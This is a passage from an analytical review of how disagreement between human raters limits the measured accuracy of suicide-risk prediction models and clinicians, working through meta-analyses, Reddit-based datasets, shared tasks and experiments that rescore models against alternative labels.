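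Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, compared the odds of suicide in higher-risk and lower-risk groups. The odds ratio was higher for machine learning (11.6, 95% interval 6.0 to 22.3) than for clinical judgement (4.7, 2.1 to 10.9), but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison may also favour machine learning, because Corke and colleagues included models' results on the data used to build them and excluded later validation tests.

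*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a newer meta-analysis of 53 studies and 35 million records. Pooled sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and study design, and specificity from 91% to 95%. Both were higher than the clinicians', but the positive predictive value was only 6% to 17% at realistic event rates. Most of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. Spittal and colleagues judge the models no better than older risk scales and too inaccurate for screening or deciding who gets treatment.

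England's guideline on self-harm advises clinicians not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. A model could therefore match experts' risk categories perfectly and still produce ratings that clinicians are advised not to use for either purpose.

### Suicide notes with a known origin

A better test of whether a model can outperform clinicians needs a reference label that doesn't depend on their opinions. Researchers found one in a collection of notes from the 1950s, because the origin of each note was known. Men who died by suicide had written 33 of them, and matched volunteers had written another 33 when asked to imagine that they were about to take their own lives.

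In *Using Natural Language Processing to Classify Suicide Notes* (2008), Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues asked five mental health professionals to distinguish notes written by people who died by suicide from simulated ones. The professionals were right 71% of the time and the best algorithm 78%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Pestian, Nasrallah and colleagues (2010), in *Suicide Note Classification Using Natural Language Processing*, repeated the test with 11 professionals and 31 trainees in psychiatry. The results table lists scores of 51% for the trainees, 61% for the professionals and 74% for the best algorithm, but the abstract lists 49%, 63% and 78%.

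The researchers suggest that the people relied mainly on content and the algorithms used mainly structure. Genuine notes averaged 109 words and simulated ones 66, and the genuine notes were easier to read. The best algorithm combined features such as sentence length, punctuation and reading level. In the 2008 test, adding emotional content made the algorithms less accurate, even though the professionals relied on it most.

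If a professional's answers had been the reference labels in 2010, the best algorithm would have looked little better than a coin toss, even though it was more accurate than the professional. By the earlier formula for independent errors, a model that is right on 74% of notes would agree with a professional who is right on 61% only about 55% of the time.

The size of the model's lead is uncertain. The best of ten algorithms scored 74%, but the worst scored about the same as the professionals. The training samples also came from the same 66 notes as the test, although the researchers applied a statistical correction for this. With 66 notes, the 95% interval for a score of 74% is roughly 63% to 83%.

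The task also differed from risk assessment. Volunteers asked to imagine a suicide note may write less, in which case length would help to identify the imagined notes but would not indicate a person's risk of suicide. Much of the later research, including the studies that Corke and Spittal reviewed, has used hospital records to predict self-harm or death.

### The limits of outcome labels

Recorded outcomes avoid the problem of choosing between two clinicians' opinions, but they bring errors and limits of their own.

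Chance limits how accurately anyone can predict suicide attempts. Suppose that, given everything a clinician or model could know, a patient has a 20% chance of attempting suicide within a year. The best prediction for such patients is that they will not make an attempt, and it will be wrong 20% of the time. If no patient's chance is above 50%, the most accurate model possible flags nobody, and its error rate equals the share of patients who make an attempt. When attempts are rare, this model is highly accurate but useless for finding people who need help.

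Rarity also limits the positive predictive value. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often a model flags people who later have the event than people who don't. Spittal and colleagues' pooled estimates for machine learning were between 6.5 and 9.9, and they used 10 to illustrate the effect of event rates. The clinicians in Woodford's meta-analysis had a ratio of about 2. The table applies ratios of 10 and 2 to different groups, assuming that each ratio stays the same across groups.

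| Group and outcome | Share with the event in a year | Positive predictive value, ratio of 2 | Positive predictive value, ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| After psychiatric hospital discharge, suicide | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm, suicide | 2% | 4% | 17% |
| After hospital treatment for self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 28% | 66% |
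| Research sample built with equal numbers of cases and controls | 50% | 67% | 91% |

The bottom row shows why a model can look excellent in a study and do poorly in a clinic. Researchers who select equal numbers of people with and without the event create an event rate of 50%, which no ordinary service would see.

The length of follow-up matters for the same reason. Teismann and colleagues modelled suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital. Assuming 56% sensitivity and 79% specificity, they estimated about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction over a year and about 660 over a week. If a patient rated high-risk dies three months after discharge, the same rating counts as correct over a year but as a false alarm over a week.

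Clinicians can also change the outcome they are trying to predict. Suppose 44 of 100 patients rated high-risk would harm themselves without extra help, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The records will show 22 events and 78 apparent false alarms, although treatment prevented self-harm in 22 of those 78 patients. A model trained on the records might even associate some warning signs with lower risk, because staff responded to them.

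Teismann and colleagues report that brief safety planning can reduce repeat suicide attempts. They also describe an Australian service that replaced risk categories with assessments of patients' needs and current severity. Return visits for suicide attempts then fell by 35%, though other changes may have contributed.

Treatment is unlikely to explain all of the clinicians' poor results. Even if it had prevented half of the self-harm in Woodford's high-risk groups and none in the low-risk groups, the clinicians' sensitivity without treatment would have been only about 47%, instead of 31%.

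Even the recorded manner of a death can be wrong. *Method overtness, forensic autopsy, and the evidentiary suicide note* reports that investigators had documented an authenticated note in only 31% of 32,151 registered suicides in 17 US states. In the other cases, officials had to establish intent from other evidence. When they can't, they may record the intent as undetermined, which leaves some suicides out of the count. Errors in the coded circumstances of a death can also mislead models trained on them.

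If officials miss one suicide in five, a model that perfectly identifies who will die by suicide will have a measured positive predictive value of 80%. The share they miss may also differ between groups. Rahman, Mozer and colleagues analysed case narratives from 37 US states to look for suicides among deaths of undetermined intent, and fitted separate models by race to study differences in misclassification (*Using natural language processing to improve suicide classification requires consideration of race*). If officials miss more suicides in one racial group, a model that is equally accurate across groups will appear to raise more false alarms in that group.

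## Suicide-risk datasets labelled by several people

Researchers who study anonymous online posts usually can't find out what happened to the writers, so they test their models against raters' judgements. Several teams have had more than one person label the same posts or users, but few have published enough detail to calculate a ceiling on accuracy. A dataset from the University of Maryland is the most useful, because its creators published a full table comparing two pairs of experts.

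### Four experts and 245 users

Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, collected posts from r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support forum on Reddit. Raters read what each user had written on the forum and rated that user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. "Moderate" meant signs of a genuine risk of an attempt, and "severe" meant a high risk of an attempt in the near future.

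Four specialists in assessing suicide risk independently labelled 245 randomly chosen users. Two received short instructions that defined the categories and asked them to follow their training. The other two received long instructions that also listed risk factors under the headings of thoughts, feelings, logistics and context. The list included feeling like a burden to others, so the long instructions would have left raters A and B less room to disagree about the message in the first section. Both sets of instructions told raters to keep the higher rating if a user's later posts sounded safer than earlier ones.

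Krippendorff's alpha, averaged over the six pairs of experts, was 0.812, just above the conventional standard of 0.8 for reliable labels. Paid online crowd workers used the long instructions and reached an alpha of 0.554 on a larger set of users.

Shing and colleagues also combined the labels from each pair of experts into one consensus label per user. The table compares the consensus labels from the pair given long instructions (rows) with those from the pair given short instructions (columns).

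| | Short: none | Short: low | Short: moderate | Short: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long: none | 36 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 38 |
| Long: low | 5 | 16 | 34 | 3 | 58 |
| Long: moderate | 1 | 0 | 56 | 14 | 71 |
| Long: severe | 0 | 0 | 17 | 61 | 78 |
| Total | 42 | 17 | 108 | 78 | 245 |

The two raters in each pair gave the same label to 169 of the 245 users, or 69%. Chance agreement is 27.2%, so kappa is (0.690 − 0.272) / (1 − 0.272), or 0.57. Because the raters disagreed on the other 31% of users, no model can average more than 84.5% accuracy against both sets of labels. This cap is exact for these 245 users, and its 95% interval for other users of the same forum is about 81% to 87%.

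### Why alpha is 0.81 when exact agreement is 69%

Kappa, as calculated here, weights all disagreements equally. Alpha can count near misses as smaller disagreements, depending on how the researcher defines the distance between two labels. Shing and colleagues do not name the distance they used, but readers can test the usual options against the table.

| Distance between labels | Alpha for the two pairs' consensus labels |
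|---|---|
| Nominal: all disagreements count equally | 0.57 |
| Ordinal: depends on how many ratings lie between the two labels | 0.80 |
| Interval: the square of the number of levels apart | 0.83 |

The six published alphas range from 0.768 to 0.837. They almost certainly use an ordinal or interval distance, because an alpha of 0.81 with the nominal distance would require about 86% exact agreement.

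Partial credit makes a large difference here because 71 of the 76 disagreements are only one level apart. Under the interval distance, the average squared gap between the pairs' labels is 0.37. Shuffling all the labels at random would raise it to 2.20, and one minus the ratio of 0.37 to 2.20 is 0.83. An alpha of 0.81 therefore means that the experts ranked users in much the same order, not that they chose the same category 81% of the time.

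The published alphas also measure agreement between individual experts, whereas the table compares consensus labels. Combining two experts' labels would normally make the result more stable, but Shing and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's model, which has 27 unknowns for two raters and four categories. The two raters' labels provide only 15 independent numbers for estimating them, so the result depends partly on the algorithm's starting values or prior assumptions.

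The consensus labels are odd. Both pairs of experts classified the same 61 users as severe, but the consensus of all four put only 44 users in that category, so at least 17 of the 61 were placed in a lower one. This may be because, when experts were split between "moderate" and "severe", the model chose "severe" if it had two experts' labels and "moderate" if it had four.

The dataset's reference label is the consensus of all four experts. The 84.5% cap applies to a model scored against both pairs and can't be carried over to one scored against the consensus. Estimating the ceiling for the consensus would require the four experts' individual labels.

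### Where the experts disagreed

Of the 76 disagreements, 34 were between low and moderate risk and 31 were between moderate and severe. In all 34 disagreements between low and moderate, the long-instruction pair chose "low" and the short-instruction pair chose "moderate". The disagreements between moderate and severe were fairly balanced, with the long-instruction pair giving the higher rating 17 times and the lower one 14 times.

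The pairs probably had different thresholds for moderate risk, since random errors would not produce a 34 to 0 split. The consensus method may have exaggerated the difference, though, by resolving similar splits the same way each time.

A service could avoid some of these disagreements by asking a simpler question with fewer categories. Merging categories in the table gives a separate accuracy ceiling for each question.

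| Question | Disagreements among 245 users | Kappa | Cap on average accuracy against both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four levels? | 76 | 0.57 | 84.5% |
| Is there any risk? | 8 | 0.88 | 98.4% |
| Is the risk moderate or severe? | 39 | 0.64 | 92.0% |
| Is the risk severe? | 34 | 0.68 | 93.1% |

The pairs rarely disagreed about whether a user was at any risk, but most users of a forum for people with suicidal thoughts are at some risk. A service with limited staff would more often need to know which users are at moderate or severe risk. The pairs disagreed about that in 39 cases, and the short-instruction pair gave the higher rating in 38 of them.

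### What this does to macro F1

Researchers usually score models on this dataset with macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a small category counts as much as a large one. Between the two pairs of experts, F1 is 0.90 for no risk, 0.43 for low, 0.63 for moderate and 0.78 for severe, which gives a macro F1 of 0.68.

If the short-instruction pair had also chosen "low" for the 34 users on the border between low and moderate, F1 for low risk would have risen from 0.43 to 0.92 and macro F1 from 0.68 to 0.84. This one difference in threshold accounts for half of the gap between the pair's macro F1 and a perfect score.

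The crowd workers' consensus had a macro F1 of 0.505 against the consensus of all four experts, and it matched the experts on only 123 of 245 users. The crowd rated 84 users higher than the experts did and 38 lower. Its most common error, made 51 times, was to rate a moderate-risk user as severe. Shing and colleagues describe the crowd as erring on the side of caution, which it did on balance. But of the 159 users whom the experts considered at moderate or severe risk, the crowd placed 19 in the two lowest categories.

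The best model in the 2018 paper, a support vector machine, had a macro F1 of 0.46. The researchers trained it on crowd labels for 620 other users and tested it on the experts' labels for the same 245 users, which makes its score directly comparable with the crowd's 0.505. A model that perfectly reproduced the crowd's labels would have scored only 0.505, so the training labels were probably a greater obstacle than disagreement among the experts.

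### Instructions and expertise

Shing and colleagues conclude that the detailed instructions improved consistency. The two experts who had them reached an alpha of 0.837, compared with 0.768 for the two who did not. But each of these alphas comes from a single pair of experts, and the full set of alphas suggests a different explanation for the gap.

| | Long 2 | Short 1 | Short 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
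| Long 1 | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.823 |
| Long 2 | | 0.808 | 0.831 |
| Short 1 | | | 0.768 |

The second expert with short instructions agreed with the long-instruction experts almost as much as those experts agreed with each other, but the first expert with short instructions had the lowest agreement with everyone. The gap could therefore reflect the first expert's habits as much as the instructions. A better test would randomly assign many experts to each version of the instructions.

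*Natural language processing to identify suicidal ideation and anhedonia* provides stronger evidence that training raters together can improve agreement. Eight raters labelled 94 sentences from clinical notes with an alpha of 0.47. After training, they labelled 78 other sentences with an alpha of 0.80. Some of the improvement may have come from the new sentences being easier.

Expertise seems to matter too, because the crowd workers had the long instructions and still agreed much less than the experts did. Shing and colleagues suggest that crowd workers were less committed to the task, so clinical knowledge may not explain the whole gap.

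### The 2019 shared task

*CLPsych 2019 Shared Task* (Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which research teams built models for the Maryland dataset. The main task was to predict a user's risk level from posts on r/SuicideWatch, with 496 users for training and 125 for testing.

The organisers used crowd labels for both training and testing, although they expected the experts' labels to be more accurate. They did this to avoid a mismatch between the training and test labels, and because new crowd labels would be easier to obtain if they repeated the contest.

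Twelve teams entered the main task. The best official macro F1 was 0.481, and another version of the winning system reached 0.533. That score is not directly comparable with the crowd workers' 0.505, because the crowd was scored against expert labels and the model against crowd labels, on a different set of users. The crowd workers' alpha of 0.554 is not a ceiling on macro F1 either, because the two are different measures.

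A fair comparison would use macro F1 to score each crowd worker against the consensus of the other workers on the same 125 users. The published results do not include this score, so they do not show how close the models came to human performance. The top score of 0.533 is also somewhat optimistic, because it was chosen as the best of 33 entries after the test results were known.

The small test set adds uncertainty. The most accurate system reached 59.2%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 67%. Its macro F1 was only 0.378 because it misclassified all 13 low-risk users. Zirikly and colleagues report that most systems labelled too many moderate-risk users as severe.

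The models may have learned to overstate risk from the crowd workers, who rated 42% of the contest's users as severe. The experts' consensus rating was severe for 18% of their 245 users. A team could therefore have improved its contest score by training a model to overstate risk by the experts' standards.

One team trained its model on additional labelled posts from a different support forum, which also used four levels of risk, but the model's results became slightly worse. Zirikly and colleagues point out that the two sets of labelling instructions defined the levels differently.

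### Emotions in suicide notes

An earlier contest led to a claim that models performed nearly as well as humans. *Sentiment Analysis of Suicide Notes* (Pestian, Matykiewicz and colleagues, 2012) describes the 2011 task, in which 24 teams built systems to identify emotions in notes by people who had died by suicide. The labels covered 16 categories, including guilt, love, hopelessness and practical instructions.

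The raters were volunteers, most of whom had lost someone to suicide. At least three raters labelled each note, and an emotion became a sentence's reference label if at least two of them chose it. About 37% of sentences had a label that only one rater chose.

Agreement between raters was 0.546, measured by a version of alpha that gave partial credit when two raters chose overlapping sets of emotions. For instance, if one chose "anger" and "hate" and the other chose "anger" and "blame", the disagreement counted as one half. The best system had an F1 of 0.614. According to the paper's abstract, many systems approached the level of agreement between raters, and human-like performance was within reach.

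The two numbers do not support that conclusion. Alpha, unlike F1, corrects for chance agreement. It also compares individual raters, while the systems had to match a majority label, which is usually an easier target. The organisers would have had to calculate each rater's F1 against a majority of other raters to find the human equivalent of 0.614. In their discussion, Pestian and colleagues write more cautiously that the relationship between agreement and system performance "is not clear".

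The systems' errors are a better clue to how much room for improvement remained. All the systems shared 121 errors: 118 missed labels and 3 wrongly added ones. Removing these cases from the test would have raised the average F1 by only about 0.02. If a large share of the labels had been impossible to predict, the systems should have shared more errors. However, systems can get unpredictable labels right by luck, so this is only weak evidence that the ceiling was well above 0.614.

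The choice of raters may also have affected the labels. A preliminary analysis suggested that the bereaved volunteers used a smaller set of emotions than mental health professionals. Everyone whose note was in the collection had died by suicide, so the labels cannot be used to determine who was at greater risk.

### Newer datasets

Agreement figures for four datasets from 2025 and 2026 range from 0.56 to 0.96. All four datasets consist largely of Reddit posts, but they differ in the kinds of raters, the share of posts labelled by more than one rater, and the statistics used to measure agreement.

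*Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (Yang, Leonard and colleagues, 2025) used one computer science lecturer and four students as raters. Zheng, Tao and Zhou (2025) trained three people with some knowledge of psychology as raters for *RSD-15K*. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Patil, Tao and Gedhu, 2025) used psychologists and two trained assessors. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), one psychiatrist labelled the full dataset and two others labelled a sample.

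| Dataset | Posts labelled by more than one rater | Agreement | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Not given with the statistic | Fleiss' kappa 0.56 | Weighted F1 0.75 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 4,384 of 14,613 | Fleiss' kappa 0.72 | Accuracy 76% |
| Patil and colleagues | Not given with the statistic | Cohen's kappa 0.82 | Accuracy 73%, weighted kappa 0.88 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | 20 of 516 | Weighted kappa 0.94 to 0.96 | Accuracy 59%, weighted kappa 0.70 |

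Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters and treats all disagreements equally. Weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones, as do the ordinal and interval versions of Krippendorff's alpha.

The choice of statistic can make expertise look more important than it is. Agreement was 0.56 among the computer science raters and 0.81 among the Maryland experts, but these figures are not comparable because they come from different statistics. When all disagreements count equally, the two pairs of Maryland experts had a kappa of 0.57, almost the same as the computer science raters. This does not show that students label suicide risk as well as specialists, because the posts, categories and raters' tasks also differed.

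A rough ceiling can be estimated for the first two datasets. If the raters used each category about as often as it appears in the final labels, the computer science raters agreed on about 71% of posts. The best possible model would match a randomly chosen rater on somewhere between 71% and 83% of posts. The actual model's weighted F1 of 0.75, which is usually close to accuracy, is within that range. Disagreement between raters may therefore be limiting this model, but the calculation assumes each reference label came from one randomly chosen rater.

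The same method puts the RSD-15K raters' agreement at about 82% of the posts that all three labelled, and the ceiling between 82% and 90%. The best model's accuracy of 76% is below that range, so the model probably had room to improve. That conclusion is uncertain because raters who were unsure about a post could leave it unlabelled and send it to supervisors for a joint decision. If Zheng and colleagues left those posts out of the kappa calculation, or used the joint decisions in it, the estimates of agreement and of the ceiling would be too high.

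The dataset with trained assessors does not give a useful ceiling, because Patil and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 on a seven-level scale without saying whether it is weighted. Weighting matters a lot here, because their best model exactly matched the reference label for only 73% of posts but had a weighted kappa of 0.88. If the raters' kappa is unweighted, they agreed on more than 82% of posts and the model did worse than they did. If it is weighted, the raters' exact agreement could have been lower than the model's 73%.

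### Two disagreements in 20 posts

The highest agreement in the table comes from the smallest sample. The three psychiatrists in *Beyond the Flag* labelled the same 20 posts, and each pair disagreed on two or three, always by one level. Two disagreements in 20 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of anywhere from 3% to 30%. The cap on a model's average accuracy against two such psychiatrists could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

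The sample is especially weak for the category that is hardest for models to classify. "Ideation", which covers passive suicidal thoughts and serious distress without concrete plans, makes up 54 of the 516 posts. A random sample of 20 would contain about two of these posts on average, with an 11% chance of containing none. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the check had little power to detect disagreement about this category. They deliberately gave the other psychiatrists no joint training, which makes the close agreement stronger evidence that the written instructions produce consistent labels.

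Even so, disagreement among the psychiatrists is unlikely to explain all the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model when given no examples, which had an accuracy of 59%. The psychiatrists disagreed on three of 20 posts, and the upper end of the interval for that rate is 36%. If they disagreed that often, they would agree on 64% of posts, and the best possible model would match a randomly chosen psychiatrist at least as often.

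An experiment by Krishnan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They expanded the model's instructions to include posts the psychiatrist had labelled, then tested it on 452 others. Its accuracy rose from 60% to at most 65%. The errors that a few dozen examples removed were not part of the error floor. The model may have needed to learn where this psychiatrist drew the line between categories.

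The psychiatrist who labelled the posts also wrote the rating instructions and the model's prompt, which could favour the prompted models over the commercial moderation tools. Krishnan and colleagues accept that a higher score means closer agreement with this psychiatrist and may not mean a more correct assessment.

### How the definition of risk affects agreement

Several of these datasets use the categories "indicator", "ideation", "behaviour" and "attempt", adapted from the Columbia scale, but the same category can have different meanings in different datasets. In RSD-15K, any mention of the writer's own past attempt puts a post in the highest category, even if the writer has no suicidal thoughts now. In *Beyond the Flag*, the highest category also covers people who appear to be in immediate danger but have not made an attempt.

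The RSD-15K rule is easier to apply consistently because raters only have to find a statement about the past, whereas the Maryland categories require them to judge how likely a future attempt is. A researcher could raise agreement, and therefore the ceiling, by asking raters about past attempts instead of the likelihood of future ones. The model would then get better at finding people who mention a past attempt, which might not be what a crisis service needs.

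*A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models* uses a 2026 dataset of social media posts in Amharic. Three experts labelled sentences as suicidal or not with the help of a list of suicide-related keywords, while also considering context and intent. They agreed on more than 96% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.93. Taken at face value, this would cap a model's accuracy against two raters' labels at about 98%.

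A ceiling this high is plausible for predicting these labels. But the researchers did not record how many suicidal posts contained none of the keywords, so it is hard to know whether the raters shared a tendency to miss indirect language. If they did, a model with 98% accuracy on these labels could miss the people the raters missed.

### Removing the disputed cases

Researchers can also raise agreement by leaving out cases on which raters disagree. *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* describes a dataset in which at least four raters labelled each tweet. The researchers discarded every tweet on which fewer than 75% of the raters agreed about the main category.

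This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but a model's score on them no longer measures how it would perform on all tweets. Some doubtful cases also remain. If a large pool of raters would split 60 to 40 between two categories on a tweet, there is a 65% chance that at least three of four random raters will agree and the tweet will stay in the dataset. In about 27% of those cases, the recorded label will be the one chosen by the minority of the pool.

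Averaging the minority-label shares of the tweets that survive the filter would also underestimate the lowest possible error, even for those tweets. A tweet on which raters in general would split 60 to 40 can survive only if the labels it received split 75 to 25 or were unanimous.

Other projects have removed categories instead of individual cases. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021) started with 500 users labelled by psychiatrists and dropped the 52 in the "suicide indication" category, leaving 448. Krishnan and colleagues built a second test from 450 sentences that a clinician had written to illustrate different levels of risk. They left out 45 that were ambiguous by design, although a crisis service can't leave out ambiguous messages. Most language models did much better on the remaining 405 sentences than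 on real posts, with weighted kappas of 0.80 to 0.90.

### When each case has only one label

Many labels come from a single person. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, a review of earlier datasets, describes one project in which two psychiatrists labelled 175 posts and one of the researchers labelled another 610 in consultation with them. In RSD-15K, one rater labelled each of the 10,229 posts outside the shared sample. Hospitals have the same problem when they train a model on the risk level that one clinician entered in a patient's record.

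With only one label per patient, the disagreement rate is unknown, so nobody can compute an error floor from the labels alone. If a model matches 80% of clinicians' entries in a large test, the floor can be no higher than about 20%, because the model has already achieved that error rate. But the floor could be close to zero if the clinicians are consistent and the model is poor.

Borrowing an agreement figure from another hospital project would be risky. *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.19 among raters who judged whether 300 intensive-care notes were positive or negative in tone. The trained raters who looked for suicidal thoughts and loss of pleasure in clinical notes reached an alpha of 0.80. Both projects used hospital notes, but the questions and the raters' preparation differed.

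A hospital could ask a second clinician to read a sample of old notes and assign a risk level without seeing the original one. This would measure how consistently clinicians interpret the notes. The result could overstate their agreement about patients, because the first clinician chose what to write down and may have emphasised facts that supported the original rating, or understate it, because the second clinician never saw the patient. Measuring disagreement about patients would require two clinicians to assess the same people independently and close together in time, before reading each other's notes.

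## Experiments that score one model against different labels

To find out whether a poor score comes from the labels or the model, researchers can score the same model on the same test cases against different labels. Any change in the score must then come from the labels. Many studies that seem to do this also change something else, such as the test cases or the training labels. The sepsis trial, for instance, scored one blood test against several sets of diagnoses, but each set covered a different group of patients.

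### Two sets of labels for the same eye photographs

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that raters grade from photographs on a five-level scale. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then discussed those on which they differed until they agreed. Each photograph therefore had two reference labels from the same three people: their majority vote before the discussion and the adjudicated grade after it.

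The two labels differed on whether the disease was at least moderate for only 35 photographs, or 1.9%. The discussion added 25 cases that the majority vote had missed and removed 10 others. Krause and colleagues scored three models against both sets of labels.

| Model | AUC against majority vote | AUC against adjudicated grade |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
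| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The more careful labels lowered two of the three scores, so the majority vote had made the earlier models look better than they were. This may be because the models and the specialists had overlooked the same small lesions, some of which took up a single pixel or less in the images given to the earliest model. The final model's score did not change, perhaps partly because the researchers had used adjudicated grades for 3,737 other photographs to choose its settings.

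If the 35 changes had fallen on random photographs, even a model that perfectly separated the adjudicated cases would have had an AUC of only about 0.967 against the majority vote. The final model reached 0.986, which suggests that most of the disputed photographs were borderline and that the model gave them middling scores. A correction that assumed random errors would have overestimated how much the label errors lowered the measured AUC.

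Scoring against the majority vote also understated the benefit of sharper images. For detecting disease that was at least mild, sharper images raised the AUC by only about 1% against the majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. A team with only the majority-vote labels might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computing.

A single specialist's labels would have been even worse. Before the discussion, each specialist had identified 74% to 82% of the cases that the group later graded as moderate or worse. If one of them had supplied the reference labels, 18% to 26% of the cases that a perfect model flagged would have been counted as false alarms.

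The specialists could still have shared some mistakes after the discussion. They also refined the boundaries between grades as they worked, and later said they had been more precise than clinicians usually are in practice. Part of the change in the models' scores may therefore reflect a stricter definition of the disease.

### Three, four or five experts out of five

Cif, Demailly and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping*, scored one model against several sets of labels, each made by combining the same raters' votes under a different rule. The model analysed videos of children for eight kinds of involuntary movement, such as tremor and tics. Five experts had judged whether each child showed each kind. The researchers used five children to adjust the model's cut-offs and seven others to test it, which gave 56 yes-or-no decisions.

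They counted a movement as present if at least three, at least four or all five experts had reported it.

| Experts needed for "present" | Correct before adjustment | Correct after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 45 of 56 (80%) | 47 of 56 (84%) |
| At least four | 46 of 56 (82%) | 48 of 56 (86%) |
| All five | 49 of 56 (88%) | 45 of 56 (80%) |

Each version of the model gave the same answers in every row, but the adjusted version was better under the first two rules and worse under the third. It marked 18 movements as present, while the unadjusted version marked 10. Under the unanimous rule, a movement that four of the five experts saw counts as absent, so the adjusted version had more false alarms. The researchers had also adjusted its cut-offs to fit the three-of-five labels, which favored it under that rule.

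Seven children are too few to show which version is better. The 95% interval for 47 correct answers out of 56 is 72% to 91%, and the real uncertainty is larger because each child contributed eight decisions. But the reversal shows that a team could change which version looks better just by changing the voting rule.

### Leaving out disputed cases

Cif and colleagues also repeated the test using only the decisions on which all five experts agreed. There were 37 of these among the 56 decisions, and the adjusted model was right on 33 of them, or 89%. On the other 19, it matched the majority of the experts 14 times, or 74%. Excluding those 19 therefore raised the same model's accuracy from 84% to 89%. As in the Twitter project that discarded disputed tweets, this filter removes hard cases along with unreliable labels.

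Leaving out disputed cases can also lower a score. When Cif and colleagues dropped only the 13 decisions on which one or two experts had reported a movement, the unadjusted model's accuracy fell from 80% to 74%. The majority label for all 13 was "absent", and the model had got them all right because it rarely classified a movement as present.

Researchers can make a test harder by accident. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used a public dataset in which three dermatologists had reviewed each case. To compare models with individual dermatologists, the researchers had to reconstruct which diagnoses each dermatologist had given, and could do this for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. The dermatologists had been less confident about those 78 cases than about the 240 excluded ones, and their combined diagnoses pointed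 less clearly to a single condition. A model's score on the 78 cases may therefore be lower than on all 318.

It is safer to keep every case and report the score separately for each level of agreement. Another option is to build the uncertainty into the score. *Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth*, by Stutz and colleagues, addresses this problem and is cited in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026). One way is to draw the reference label at random many times, with probabilities that reflect the dermatologists' opinions. This is like scoring a model against a random rater, and it shows how much the total score varies from draw to draw.

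### When the posts change as well as the labels

Studies of suicidal posts have reported much larger changes in score, but with less control over the cause. Dzafic, Kavut and Bayram (2025), in *Rethinking Suicidal Ideation Detection*, tested two publicly available classifiers on three collections of Reddit posts. Two collections were labelled automatically, according to the forum in which each post appeared, and psychiatrists labelled the third.

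| Source of labels | Where the non-suicidal posts came from | AUC of first classifier | AUC of second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | A forum for teenagers | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Forum | Forums on depression, anxiety and other problems | 0.824 | 0.810 |
| Psychiatrists | Users of r/SuicideWatch and other mental health forums | 0.573 | 0.558 |

Both classifiers also had an F1 of about 0.97 on the first collection, but 0.55 and 0.16 on the psychiatrists' labels. This difference does not necessarily mean that the automatic labels made poor classifiers look excellent.

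The middle row suggests that the labels are only part of the explanation. Its labels also came from forum names, but the AUC fell by about 0.17 or 0.18 when the non-suicidal posts came from people discussing depression and anxiety. A classifier can easily separate r/SuicideWatch from a teenagers' forum by topic, or even by length, since the suicidal posts averaged 202 words and the others 61.

The psychiatrists had also rated users, not individual posts, so a harmless post could have a suicidal label because of another post by the same user. The first classifier's developers had included the psychiatrists' dataset in its training, so unfamiliar material does not explain its low score. To isolate the effect of the labels, psychiatrists would have to label a random sample of posts from the first collection. Researchers could then score the classifiers on those posts twice, once against each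 set of labels.

### Changing the training labels

Some experiments change a model's training labels to test whether inconsistent raters produce inconsistent models. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used ratings by 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant rated the same 60 sets of patient readings on a five-level scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

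The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and applied all 11 models to 2,600 records from an outside dataset. Half of the records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed slightly more about the patients who died (Fleiss' kappa 0.267) than about those discharged (0.174).

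The models had learned from the same 60 cases, so differences between the consultants' ratings probably caused much of this disagreement. A model could rate the same patient as stable or unstable depending on which consultant's ratings it had learned from. But the two kappas come from different patients, so the lower one does not prove that training magnified the consultants' disagreement. Models trained on only 60 cases are also sensitive to small changes in the labels.

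Sylolypavan and colleagues then trained a model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants, and its F1 on the outside records was 0.254. They trained another on the majority vote of only the consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well, and its F1 was 0.438. They recommend checking how "learnable" each rater's labels are before combining them.

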